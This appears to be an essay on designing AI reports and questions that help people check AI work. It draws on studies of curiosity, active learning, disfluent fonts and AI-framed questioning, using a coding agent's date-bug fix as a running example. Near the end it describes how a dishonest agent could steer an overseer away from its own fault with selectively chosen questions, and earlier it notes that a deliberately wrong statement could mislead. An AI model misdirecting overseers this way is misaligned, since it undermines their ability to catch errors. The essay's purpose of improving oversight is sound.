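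Wilson and colleagues gave 16 business students two faulty spreadsheets without mentioning assertions. Fifteen of the students entered some anyway, and 95% of the 279 assertions were correct. The students made 74% of their assertions by editing the program's guesses in the first task, but only 33% in the second. They also started entering assertions sooner in the second task, after less than 4 minutes on average compared with more than 13 in the first. So they kept using the tool after surprise had led them to try it. Of the 93 red-circle warnings, 48 led to a corrected formula.

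There was no comparison group without the surprises, so we can't tell how many of those errors the students would have found anyway. An earlier experiment by the same group had shown that people fix more errors when the program provides correct assertions. Version B would also require more of people's curiosity. Here, curiosity only had to lead them to a tool, and once they had supplied the ranges, the tool marked where to look. The developer has no red circle to guide her, so she has to find out for herself whether the new code gets the older dates right.

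The guesses in the spreadsheet also differ from a marked gap because they are wrong answers. Users could see at a glance that nobody works −1 hours. A deliberately wrong statement in a report on a code change would be much harder to recognise, and an overseer who missed it would believe something false.

In a follow-up, *Impact of Interruption Style on End-User Debugging*, Robertson, Prabhakararao and colleagues (2004) showed the same messages to 22 more business students, but in pop-up boxes that they had to close before carrying on. These students saw an average of 46 pop-ups each. They answered 46% of the questions about how assertions work, against 67% for the original 16 students, who could open the messages when they liked. In the second task they fixed 0.16 errors a minute, against 0.26. Their confidence in their work was not clearly related to how many errors they had corrected, whereas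 the original group's was. The students were not assigned to the two groups at random, but their backgrounds were similar. Pop-ups seem to have been a poor way to arouse curiosity, at least on a task that requires people to keep several cells in mind.

Burnett's group has since applied the idea to AI products. In *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs*, Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues (2025) followed three teams as they reviewed their own interfaces. One team was building an irrigation tool for vineyards and worried that a cautious farmer would ignore its soil graphs, because nothing suggested that studying them would be useful. The team added a marker to the graph that opened a note about when and how much to water. Anderson and colleagues explain such fixes with a cost-benefit model of attention, much like the one Vasconcelos and colleagues applied to checking. The team only imagined the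 farmer's reaction, and the study did not measure what real farmers did.

### Why people check AI output now

Many people already check what AI tells them, and they give reasons other than curiosity. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, which included an open-ended question about whether, why and how they check results. Of the 890 who gave a relevant answer, 75% reported checking at least sometimes and 13% always. Some checked because the topic mattered or the work would go to a client, and others because they had seen the AI make mistakes before. People who didn't check said that they trusted the AI, that the task was unimportant, or that checking would defeat the purpose of using it.

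These accounts of people's habits are self-reported and probably flattering. In the question-answering experiment that Warren and colleagues used for comparison, people usually opened no sources. The reasons people gave may be more reliable than the percentages. They suggest that responsibility can make someone check even when she isn't curious, which supports the premise. A developer may look up the oldest date because she would be blamed for the fault, and version B would still have helped by showing her what to look up.

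About 11% of respondents said they check when a result looks suspicious, absurd or contrary to what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that such people may not check output whose only errors are hard to spot. Curiosity that depends on surprise has the same weakness. Nothing in version A looks wrong the way negative working hours would. A marked gap could give people a reason to check even when the output doesn't look suspicious.

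Survey respondents also highlighted phrases they liked or disliked in sample notices. They responded much better to "Verify the results" than to "AI can make mistakes", and some wanted more detail on how to verify. This fits the distinction between a marked gap and vagueness, but it shows only which wording people prefer, because Kelley and colleagues did not test whether either notice led anyone to check.

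### When the dangerous question is the dull one

Curiosity follows what is interesting, which may not be what is dangerous. Using entropy to measure interest shows the problem clearly, because entropy measures uncertainty and not harm. Suppose a change has a 50% chance of mislabeling a button, which would cost $10 to fix, and a 1% chance of corrupting customer records, which would cost $20,000. The expected loss is $5 for the label and $200 for the records. But the entropy is 1 bit for the label and about 0.08 bits for the records, so by this measure the label is about twelve times as interesting, even though its expected loss is a fortieth as large.

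In Golman and Loewenstein's theory, importance can make up some of the difference, because important questions get more attention. The records would have the stronger pull only if the developer gave them more than twelve times as much attention as the label. In the experiments in *The demand for and avoidance of information*, people sought information more when it felt important and when the question had come up recently. Liquin and Lombrozo found that expected usefulness makes people curious, though their 2023 review adds that people's sense of what will be useful is imperfect.

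Fear of the answer can discourage people from filling a gap. Golman and Loewenstein argue that people avoid information about things they dislike thinking about, and note that some refuse medical tests even when the tests are free. A developer who has merged thirty changes from the same agent this month may not want to learn that it has been mishandling dates all along.

The objection is therefore partly right, and it applies most to a design that lets overseers follow whatever interests them. The person or agent writing the questions can choose them by expected harm and explain the consequence. "No test covers dates before 1970" is less dull if the writer adds that the database stores dates of birth, because the company then almost certainly has customers born before 1970 whose birthdays the new code could get wrong.

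## Desirable difficulties and active learning: better learning is not the same as better checking

A developer who follows up the question about dates before 1970 does work that a finished report would have spared her. Education research gives a reason to welcome this, since decades of results show that students often remember more when their teachers leave them something to work out. But most of these results concern what people know later, whereas an overseer has to catch the error in front of her.

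### Performance now and learning later

In 1994 the psychologist Robert Bjork wrote about "desirable difficulties", conditions that make practice harder now but improve later memory or transfer (using what one has learned on a new problem). The idea depends on distinguishing performance, which is how well people do while they practise, from learning, which is the change that remains afterwards and has to be measured with a later test. *Learning Versus Performance*, by Soderstrom and Bjork, reviews research on physical skills and verbal material that illustrates the difference.

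One desirable difficulty is having to produce a word instead of reading it. *Fortune Favors the Bold (and the Italicized)* (Oppenheimer, Diemand-Yauman and Vaughan, 2010) describes an experiment in which some people read word pairs such as "bread : butter" while others filled in the missing letters in "bread : b_tt_r". The second group recalled more. Psychologists call this the generation effect. Sharon Bertsch and colleagues pooled 86 studies of it in 2007 and found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who generated the words would outscore about two thirds of those who read them.

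Retrieval practice, or trying to recall something instead of reviewing it, shows the conflict between performance and learning more clearly. In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had 120 students read short passages. The students then either read a passage again or wrote down what they could remember of it, without being told what they had missed. The table shows the share of the passage they recalled on a final test.

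| Time until the final test | Read twice | Read once, then recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

After five minutes, rereading looked like the better method. In a second experiment, students who only reread a passage were the most confident that they would remember it, but they remembered the least a week later.

An overseer who reads a report and decides at once is like the students who took the test after five minutes. If version B makes her work out how the new code treats negative numbers, she may still remember it next month, when another fix has the same flaw. That would be useful, but it doesn't show whether she is more likely to catch the flaw today. Recalling a passage is also a different task from finding a mistake in one.

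### Texts with missing links

Danielle McNamara, Eileen Kintsch and colleagues came closer to testing gaps in an explanation in *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (1996). They gave school students one of four versions of a text about heart disease. The versions differed in how well each sentence connected to the next and how clearly they signalled the text's overall structure. The fullest version spelled out connections that the sparsest left to the reader. For example, a sparse text might say that a baby has a hole between the two sides of the heart and that the baby's skin looks blue, without saying how the two are related. A reader can work out the connection if they know that the lungs put oxygen into the blood and that blood low in oxygen is darker.

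Students who knew little about the subject did better with the full text. Those who knew more did better with the sparse text, but only on tasks that required understanding, such as solving problems and drawing inferences. McNamara and colleagues concluded that the gaps in the sparse text had forced these readers to use what they already knew.

This result is well known, but studies have not found it consistently. *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition* (Long, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) lists three patterns from this line of research. In some comparisons, the missing links made no difference to understanding. In others, they helped knowledgeable readers and made no difference to the rest. Only some comparisons showed the full reversal, in which the missing links helped knowledgeable readers and hurt the rest.

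Long and colleagues then ran their own test with 108 students and plot summaries of *Star Trek* episodes. One version explained who the characters were and what the technical terms meant, and the other left much of this out. The effect of the background information on how vividly students remembered the stories depended on how well they knew the series. This is further evidence that prior knowledge matters, but the experiment measured memory, and the stories were easy to follow in either version.

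These results fit Bjork's later account of desirable difficulties. In *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* (2016), Bjork writes that a difficulty is undesirable if learners lack the knowledge or cues they need to produce the missing information.

For an experienced developer, "No test covers dates before 1970" may be enough. She knows how programs store time, so she thinks of negative numbers and tries one. A new colleague may wonder what is special about 1970, find nothing odd in the code and merge it. He needs a longer report, perhaps one that says earlier dates are stored as negative numbers and suggests a date to try. He then has less to work out, but he still does the check that could reveal the fault. A company can't just ask its developers which report they need. In Danry and colleagues' experiment with news headlines, people who considered themselves knowledgeable were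 no better protected against false explanations.

Expert overseers may miss an AI's error by filling a gap in its explanation from their own knowledge, a danger the students didn't face. The text about heart disease was true, so readers who correctly filled in a missing link understood the subject better. But an AI's explanation may have a missing link because the reasoning is wrong. For example, the report that the new code "converts each time to a whole number of days, so every date now comes out correctly" leaves out how the code gets rid of the fraction. A developer who knows that it should round down may assume that it does, so a faulty fix looks sound to her. The danger is smaller with a marked gap like the one in version B, because filling it requires a fact about the database that she can't supply from general knowledge.

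### Learning more and feeling it less

In education, active learning means learning by working on problems instead of listening. (In machine learning, it is an unrelated method in which an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled.) In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues compared active classes with lectures in introductory physics courses at Harvard and asked students how much they thought they had learned.

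The researchers randomly split the students into two groups with different instructors. In one class, on forces in balance, the first group had active teaching and the second had a lecture. In the next class, on fluids, the groups swapped, so each of the 149 students experienced both methods. Both methods used the same slides, handouts and solutions. In the lectures, the instructor explained the solution to each problem while students filled it in. In the active classes, students first tried the problem in small groups while the instructor went round asking questions and offering help.

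Each class ended with a 12-question multiple-choice test written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after active classes than after lectures, but their sense of how much they had learned was 0.56 standard deviations lower. Deslauriers and colleagues think the students took the extra effort as a sign that they were learning badly, while a smooth lecture gave them a misleading feeling of progress. That feeling is the sense of clarity Nguyen describes, and here the test scores showed that it was wrong.

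Students don't always react this way. Medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt they had learned more in the active sessions, possibly because years of study had made them better judges of their own learning. The survey in *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* fits the Harvard result better. In classes with little group activity, 77% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot.

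A company that chose between versions A and B by asking its developers which they preferred could easily pick the worse one. People judging beer reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment also valued explanations that had not measurably helped them. And a company may drop an interface that takes effort to use before its benefits show. About a third of instructors who try active teaching go back to lecturing, according to Deslauriers and colleagues, and many of them cite student complaints. Explaining the benefits to students early on can help, and a company could do the same for its overseers. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, might need less persuading.

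In one respect, the physics experiment is more encouraging for version B than the work on rereading, because the students did better on a test the same day. But they had help that the developer lacks. An instructor was in the room and spent roughly half of each active class on short explanations and feedback after the group work. Every student also saw a correct solution to every problem before the test. After the developer thinks about dates before 1970, nobody tells her the right answer. If she wrongly decides that the new code handles them, she merges the fault and may remember her wrong conclusion well.

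### The failure of hard-to-read fonts

Adding difficulty to an interface is easy, and for some years psychologists thought that even an unpleasant font might make people think harder. In 2007 Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. One asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but many people say 100. Students who read the puzzles in a clear font solved 1.90 on average, while those given a faint, hard-to-read font solved 2.45. The researchers suggested that people mistook the difficulty of reading the puzzles for difficulty in the puzzles themselves, and so thought more carefully.

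Oppenheimer and colleagues then tested how hard-to-read print affects memory. They gave 28 people 90 seconds to learn facts about three imaginary species of alien. Fifteen minutes later, people who had read the facts in a clear font answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, and those who had read them in a harder font answered 86.5% correctly. In a second study, 222 high-school students in Ohio used their normal course materials, some in ugly or blurred print. Students with the harder print did better in their tests by nearly half a standard deviation overall. The difference was by far the largest in one physics course and almost zero in chemistry.

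Later experiments did not reproduce the effect on reasoning. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of 7,367 people. On average, people solved 1.43 puzzles in the clear font and 1.42 in the hard-to-read one. The original experiment was the only one of the 17 to find a significant benefit.

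Meyer and colleagues also identified what probably went wrong in the 2007 study. The whole benefit came from the widget puzzle, which 16 of 20 students solved in the hard font and only 4 of 20 in the clear one. In another sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. The hard font may therefore have seemed to help because the clear-font group happened to include few people who could solve that puzzle.

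The hard-to-read font did not help even people who were capable of solving the puzzles. In two of the experiments, Meyer and colleagues told participants that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. The 2,145 people who then solved all three puzzles had averaged 2.46 correct in the clear font and 2.45 in the hard-to-read one before the hints. Some of them needed to be told exactly which answer to reconsider, and a general impression of difficulty had not been enough. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, found no benefit for other kinds of problem either, whatever people's skill with numbers.

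The evidence on memory is less settled. Yue, Castel and Bjork (2012) noted that hard-to-read print had helped memory in some experiments, made no difference in others and sometimes harmed it. Meyer and colleagues thought a benefit for memory was still plausible. A 2018 meta-analysis, *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes*, found no such benefit, though other researchers have criticised how it coded and reported the studies.

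The most useful finding for oversight is that people spent longer on the puzzles in the hard font but caught no more of their own mistakes. In the experiments that measured time, they spent about 53 seconds with the hard font and 50 with the clear one. A company that judged an interface by how long overseers spent on each report would have counted the hard font as a success.

Effort is useful when a task can't be done without the thinking one wants to encourage. This would explain why missing letters help people remember "butter" while faint letters don't help them solve the widget problem. A person completing "b_tt_r" has to think of the word she will need later, but someone reading a faint puzzle only has to make out the letters, and is then as likely as anyone to give the wrong answer of 100 minutes. Hiding the test results behind three clicks, or writing the report in denser prose, would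 likewise only slow the developer down. A question about the oldest date in the database is more promising because answering it brings her closer to the fault.

Even while their results looked good, Oppenheimer and colleagues also raised the concern that if a hard-to-read font works as an alarm, people may stop responding once they are used to it. The same might happen with a question at the end of every report.

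### What people learn from an AI's help

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina, 2022) reports three experiments on whether people learn from an AI's explanations. Participants made decisions about nutrition with help from a simulated AI. In the first experiment, they saw a recommendation with an explanation. They made better decisions than people without help but learned nothing measurable. In the second, they chose for themselves before seeing the recommendation and explanation, and the results were the same. In the third, they saw only the explanation and had to reach their own conclusion. This time they made better decisions and also learned.

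Gajos and Mamykina interpret this to mean that people had to engage with the explanation to get an answer from it. This supports leaving the verdict out of version B, since a developer who sees "safe to merge" can finish without using the rest of the report. It also suggests that effort alone is not enough, because people who decided first had already made an effort. But the third group had no recommendation to accept or reject, so the experiment can't show whether people who learn this way get better at noticing when an AI is wrong.

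A month of practice with a persuasive AI seems to have taught people even less. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people judge whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer with evidence from a web search, and judged them again. Then they judged new items without help.

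People were an average of 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot's help. On the new items that followed, their accuracy was 15 points lower in week four than in the first session. Nearly all of this drop was on fake items. Accuracy on real items did not improve, as it should have if people had simply become more willing to call everything real.

This may not show a loss of skill, because accuracy fell less in the judgements people made at the start of each session, before they had used the chatbot that day. Those judgements were 6.8 points less accurate in week four than in the first session, and chance could explain the difference. Rani and colleagues infer that people partly recovered between sessions, and that tiredness or a short-lived dependence on the chatbot may explain some of the larger fall. No comparison group did the same task for a month without AI, so boredom with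 the study could also have contributed. The study gives stronger evidence that people failed to get better at judging news alone after three sessions of expert-sounding correction.

Rani and colleagues classed 18 participants as having started out sceptical of the AI and come to believe it was teaching them. The researchers contrast this belief with the decline in accuracy, but they report that decline only for the whole group.

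Rani and colleagues looked at whether people did better when the chatbot asked guiding questions instead of arguing. For fake items, guiding questions went with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) and higher accuracy on the unassisted items afterwards (0.29). This is the pattern of a desirable difficulty, and it would support version B if it held up. But the correlation of 0.29 was only just statistically significant, and Rani and colleagues had examined 21 conversational strategies, so one such result could easily arise by chance. Guiding questions also correlated even more strongly (0.46) with accuracy before the day's conversation. Perhaps the questions had taught people something in earlier sessions, or perhaps the chatbot asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

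Other ways of challenging people were associated with worse results. When the chatbot asked people how confident they were, they tended to do worse on the next items (−0.42). When it played devil's advocate, which happened in few cases, they tended to do worse during the conversation (−0.56). These are also correlations, but they don't support the idea that any question helps.

Rani and colleagues had also removed in advance the six news items that the chatbot got wrong, so agreeing with it was always correct. Participants therefore could not overrely on the AI in the strict sense or practise catching its errors.

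### Catching today's error and keeping the skill to do it

Teachers can accept lower performance during practice in return for learning later, because a mistake in a classroom does almost no harm. An overseer's mistakes affect customers or patients, so she can't accept lower performance as freely.

Suppose that 2 of every 100 fixes are faulty and the developer reads 40 reports a week, so she sees an average of 0.8 faulty fixes a week. Suppose also a harder kind of report lowers the share she catches from 60% to 50% for ten weeks, while she learns, and raises it to 70% after that. In the first ten weeks she will see an average of 8 faulty fixes and miss 0.8 more than she would have with the old reports. She then catches an extra 0.08 a week, so she needs ten more weeks to make up the loss. If she changes jobs after three months, the harder reports will have done more harm than good. They will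 also have done harm if one of the early misses corrupts the customer records.

These numbers are invented, and version B might help from the first day. Research on learning can't settle whether it would, because a method can improve learning whether it raises or lowers performance during practice. Testing whether added scrutiny finds errors requires experiments that count the errors people catch while using the interface.

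Learning still matters to oversight because the developer can't check an explanation she lacks the knowledge to question, and in a handover she would have to do the work herself. Rani and colleagues also cite research in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer on their own after using an AI tool for it. If an interface helps people catch errors now but they forget how the work is done, they could become unable to catch later ones. The same applies to people who rate AI outputs, if they improve with practice.

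Overseers can learn this skill outside live work. A company could give its developers old fixes whose faults it has since discovered, without the verdicts and with few hints, and show them the answers afterwards. The developers would see far more faults than the 0.8 a week that come up in normal work and get the feedback that the physics students had, and missing a fault would do no harm. In the reports on new fixes, the agent could give them all the help it has, including a list of dates before 1970 and what the code does with them.

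## Turning the explanation into a question

An agent that has found a weak spot in its own work can state it or ask about it. Version B does both by stating that no test covers dates before 1970 and then asking whether any customer record contains such a date. Several research groups have built systems that mostly ask questions, because they expect people to think harder when they have to answer a question than when they only have to agree.

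### How AI-framed questioning works

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, call their method AI-framed questioning. They tried it on arguments about divisive social issues, which people had to judge as logically valid or not. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* shows one of them. It concludes that no government action can bring about equality of opportunity, because Britain's 2010 Equality Bill ended in repeal. The method has three steps:

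1. The system classifies the argument as valid or invalid. This one is invalid.
2. It finds the consideration behind that classification. Here, the argument jumps from one bill to everything a government could do.
3. It puts the consideration as a question and leaves out the classification. The reader sees, roughly: if one bill didn't bring about equality of opportunity, does it follow that no other government action could?

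An ordinary explanation would instead give the results of the first two steps, telling the reader that the argument is invalid and why.

The experiment divided 204 participants into three groups. One judged the arguments without feedback, one saw an AI's verdict with an ordinary explanation, and one saw questions. The AI was always right. People who saw questions recognised significantly more of the flawed arguments than either other group. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* gives figures for one argument, which claimed that violent video games cause aggression because one player had stabbed another. Half the participants accepted it when they read it as a statement, while 70% spotted the faulty generalisation when they read a question about it. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people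 want more information before they decided.

The comparison with explanations is surprising, because people who saw the AI's verdicts could have got every answer right by copying them. Some must have rejected correct verdicts. Perhaps people dislike being told what to think about divisive subjects, and a question avoids that reaction. If so, the experiment shows a good way to get people to accept a correct judgement. Because the AI was never wrong, the experiment couldn't test whether questions also help people catch an incorrect one.

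Part of the gain may also come from readers simply being more suspicious. Danry and colleagues claim the gain for flawed arguments, and someone who calls every argument invalid will get all of those right. The question about the British bill encourages suspicion, since few people who read "does it follow" will expect the answer to be yes. That question is also easier to answer than the one in version B, because the reader needs only the argument itself, whereas the developer has to open the database.

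### Reflection machines and ten kinds of question

A reflection machine questions a decision that someone is about to make with an AI's help. Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Reflection Machines*, propose it as a second system alongside the one that gives recommendations. They write that the first system thinks "for" the doctor and the second "against" them. The second system receives the facts of the case and the recommendation, and perhaps also a record of how the doctor has been deciding. It then looks for three things to ask about:

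- the weakest evidence for the decision the doctor has accepted
- the strongest evidence for the alternative
- missing evidence, such as a test nobody has done, that could have changed the recommendation

Haselager and colleagues give the example of a 40-year-old man whose back pain spread to both legs when he walked and eased when he rested. A decision tool estimated his benefit from surgery at 28%, and the surgeon sent him to a programme of physical and psychological treatment. The pain persisted. A physiotherapist on the programme then thought of spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. A scan confirmed it, and three months after an operation the man had no symptoms. Haselager and colleagues suggest that a reflection machine could have prompted the surgeon to think of stenosis earlier. However, the machine would have needed the physiotherapist's knowledge, which the decision tool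 evidently lacked.

*A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) sets out questions that a machine could ask the person it assists. It combines a scheme teachers use for Socratic questioning, which brings out a student's reasons and assumptions, with a bank of more than 50 questions that people commonly ask about AI systems. Designers use the bank to choose an explanation that answers a user's question. Fischer and colleagues instead use the explanation to form a question for the user. For example, if the explanation lists a patient's age as a strong influence on the prediction, the system can ask the doctor whether age matters in this case.

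The result is a list of ten types. Their own examples are mostly medical, but the types also fit the date fix.

| Subject of the question | Example for the date fix |
|---|---|
| Information about the case | Do the customers who reported wrong dates all live in one time zone? |
| Relevance of the data | Do the dates in the tests resemble those in the database? |
| Data behind the AI model | Is the company's date library newer than the agent's training data? |
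| Step from data to recommendation | Does "safe to merge" follow from "all tests pass"? |
| Alternatives | Could a standard library function replace the new code? |
| The decision-maker's assumptions | Are you assuming that every stored date is recent? |
| Preferences of those affected | Would customers rather wait a week for a better-tested fix? |
| Consequences | Which letters would go out with a wrong date if the fix is faulty? |
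| Smaller changes that might help | Would one more test make this safe enough to merge? |
| Behaviour of the AI model | Would the agent still recommend merging if one test had failed? |

Two or three of these questions could lead the developer to consider dates before 1970. She could answer most of the others carefully and still merge the faulty code, so a designer also needs a way to choose the right question for the case.

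An orthopaedic surgeon and an orthopaedics researcher who reviewed the list saw no obvious gaps. One of them said that a system that derives its questions from data can hardly ask about information missing from the data. Fischer and colleagues suggest using general questions for such information, such as whether the doctor has considered all the relevant information. They did not test whether any of the ten types improves decisions.

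### What six spine specialists thought of the questions

The back-pain prototype from 2026 shows five such questions beside its treatment predictions. One asks when the patient had an earlier operation and on which part of the spine, with a note that previous surgery reduces the effect of a new operation by 15% to 25%. Another asks whether the patient's age of 47 is relevant, because it is close to a warning threshold of 50.

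Fischer and colleagues interviewed six spine specialists who knew the underlying tool from their own practice. The feedback was mostly unfavourable. The specialists did not expect the questions to help them much in reflecting on their decisions, because they already considered some of the factors, such as previous operations, and thought others, such as age, less important. They did think the questions could be useful reminders when a doctor is less focused, for example at the end of the day. The questions could also help novices understand the tool, in which a previous operation can have a large effect on the prediction even if it took place 20 years ago and hardly matters any more.

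From the interviews, Fischer and colleagues drew five properties that make a question useful:

- It fits the context.
- It concerns something outside the doctor's standard reasoning.
- The doctor can answer it and act on the answer.
- It comes at the right time.
- It doesn't demand too much.

The second property is hard to achieve with questions built from a tool's own inputs. Developers choose those inputs because specialists already know they matter. A coding agent has a similar problem if it asks an experienced programmer whether she has read the test results.

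Six opinions aren't enough to tell whether the questions would have helped catch errors. The physics students at Harvard also had a lower opinion of the teaching method that helped them learn more. But the specialists' reasons are specific and believable, and doctors who don't expect the questions to help will probably soon stop reading them.

Fischer and colleagues have since tried using a language model to write the questions. The decision tool makes its prediction, and a technique called LIME estimates how much each fact about the patient raised or lowered it. The language model then turns the prediction and the estimates into a question. One such question was why the doctor would prefer non-surgical care despite concerns about expected recovery, earlier surgery and neuromuscular conditions.

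A few of the generated questions named variables that were not in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels. A doctor could reasonably infer from such a question that the tool had used a blood test, and she might then search for a result that had no bearing on the prediction. She would also have trouble recognising the mistake, because a question contains no claim for her to check.

Fischer and colleagues suggest giving the language model access to medical knowledge. A cruder safeguard would reject any question that mentions a variable outside the data. That would stop the haemoglobin questions, but also questions about missing evidence, which Haselager and colleagues particularly wanted and which might have helped the man with stenosis.

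Another option is to write several questions and select one, as the writing tutor described in *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) does. Several question writers each work on a different weakness in a student's essay, and a separate step picks the best question. That step judges questions first on their relevance to a weakness and then on whether the student can answer them without outside research. The second criterion makes sense for someone revising an essay, but an overseer's tool would have to drop it. Version B's question is useful because the developer can't answer it without looking outside the report.

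### "What if" questions and questions about assumptions

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of question for people reviewing AI work. In the study, 214 participants reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, the AI had written a plan of four to six steps and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps.

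Participants first rated how ready the work was. Each then did one of the following, depending on the group:

- **Assumptions (45 people).** They picked at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed there, by choosing from a list or writing their own answer.
- **What if (50 people).** They picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
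- **Both (59 people).** They answered the assumptions prompt and then the "what if" prompt.
- **No prompt (60 people).** They clicked a button to go on.

Finally, they rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted a response as overreliant if the feedback accepted faulty work.

Overreliance was highest with the "what if" prompt and lowest with the assumptions prompt. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). The reported effect size was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a gap of at most about 20 percentage points. But neither prompt differed significantly from no prompt. The experiment therefore gives better evidence for choosing the assumptions prompt over the "what if" prompt than for using either one.

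A second analysis in the appendix, which adjusts for the task and for personal traits, puts accuracy in the opposite order: 58% with the "what if" prompt, 52% with no prompt, 42% with both prompts and 33% with the assumptions prompt. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe it as consistent with their main result. The most likely explanation for the reversal is that the codes for right and wrong answers were swapped. The task results are also reversed from the main analysis, with people apparently more accurate on faulty work than on sound work. If the codes were swapped, the percentages are error rates, and accuracy was 67% with the assumptions prompt and 42% with "what if", which would fit the main result well. But this is a guess about someone else's data, and the finding is less secure than the paper's summary suggests.

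Ghosh and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort each question takes. An assumption is already part of a step, so a reader can find it by looking at that step. To answer a "what if" question properly, the reader has to imagine a different outcome and follow its consequences through the rest of the plan. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant said "what if" questions took more mental work than expected, and another complained that they interrupted their thinking. A third had skimmed a draft and didn't know where to start checking. Because of the assumptions prompt, this person went back to one step of the plan, where the AI had relied on information that the task materials didn't contain.

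The assumption choices were also more specific than the "what if" prompts. A language model had written them separately for each step of the plan, while the "what if" prompts came from a template. In the date fix, a question like "Does this step assume that all dates are after 1970?" would tell the developer where to look, which "What would happen if this step failed?" wouldn't. A "what if" question with the same information, such as "What if a customer was born in 1962?", might have worked just as well.

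Participants rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either one alone, though answering both did not significantly reduce overreliance.

### Three questions about the date fix

The agent could end its report on the date bug with any of these:

> Have you considered every unusual case?

> All tests pass and the change is only four lines long, so is there any reason not to merge it today?

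> Does any customer record have a date before 1970?

The first question is as vague as a warning that some unusual dates may cause problems, and the developer can answer yes in good faith without opening the code. Fischer and colleagues' general question about whether the doctor has considered all the relevant information has the same drawback.

The second question is leading because it puts the verdict "safe to merge" as a question and makes caution sound unreasonable. A leading question can also make her too cautious. "Would you trust your customers' birthdays to untested code?" might make her hold back a sound fix.

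One way to prevent this is to instruct the system to be neutral. In *Reflecti-Mate* (2026), which concerns an AI that helps people think through big decisions, the instructions for a baseline version of the agent require neutral, non-leading questions that introduce no new viewpoints. The rule against new viewpoints protects someone making a personal choice, but it would be a mistake in oversight. If the developer has never thought about dates before 1970, the agent helps her by bringing them up.

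She can answer the third question with one database query and learn whether this gap matters for now.

The agent could ask even more directly which day the new code gives for noon on 31 December 1969. She already knows the right answer, so she would see the fault at once. But the agent could run that test itself faster than it could write the question, and should then report the result. Asking makes more sense when the agent can't get the answer, perhaps because it has no access to customer records, or when the answer depends on a decision that is hers to make.

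### Whoever asks the questions directs attention

Suppose the new code handles dates before 1970 correctly but has a time-zone bug. The developer looks into the agent's question about 1970, finds no problem and merges the change. Although the question was specific, honest and checkable, it drew her attention away from the bug.

A small calculation shows how much depends on where the question points. Suppose a change has five places where a fault could be, and exactly one of them is faulty. The developer has time to examine two, and she will recognise the fault if she looks in the right place. If she chooses at random, she finds it 40% of the time. Now a question sends her to one place and she chooses the second at random from the other four. If q is the chance that the question points to the faulty place, her chance of finding the fault is

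q + (1 − q) × ¼

If the good result from the first place satisfies her and she never looks at a second, her chance is only q.

| Source of the question | q | Finds the fault if she checks a second place | Finds the fault if she stops after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a good idea of its weak spots | 70% | 78% | 70% |
| Agent that is guessing | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Agent that avoids the fault | 0% | 25% | 0% |

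Without a question, the overseer has a 40% chance of finding the fault. An agent that guesses therefore does no harm as long as she keeps looking, but it halves her chance if a reassuring answer makes her stop. An agent that steers her away from the fault makes things worse in both cases.

An honest agent may have a low q because the ignorance that caused the fault also affects its questions. It can ask about things it knows it hasn't tested, as version B does, but it can't deliberately point to a mistake it doesn't know it could make.

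A dishonest agent could keep q at zero without writing anything false. It could ask three sensible questions about the sound parts of the change and let the developer confirm that those parts are sound. She could catch a false explanation by checking it against a good source, but questions that leave out the faulty part give her nothing to refute. She might even be more confident in the result because she did the checking herself.

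None of the experiments on questions tested what happens when a question points to the wrong place. Danry and colleagues' system always had the correct location of the flaw, and Ghosh and colleagues used the same fixed prompts for everyone. Microsoft warns designers that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells them to test these measures with the system's actual users. Those tests should include misdirected questions.

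### Separate questioners and fixed checklists

A company could have a separate system choose the questions instead of the agent, as a reflection machine does. That system has no mistakes of its own to hide, and it may notice things that the agent overlooked. How much this helps depends on how different the two systems are. If both use the same language model, they may well overlook the same things. The back-pain prototype draws its questions from the decision tool's inputs and predictions, so it would struggle to ask about a symptom that the tool doesn't record. A company could at least give the second system the code and the original bug report but withhold the agent's account of its work, to keep it from influencing the questions.

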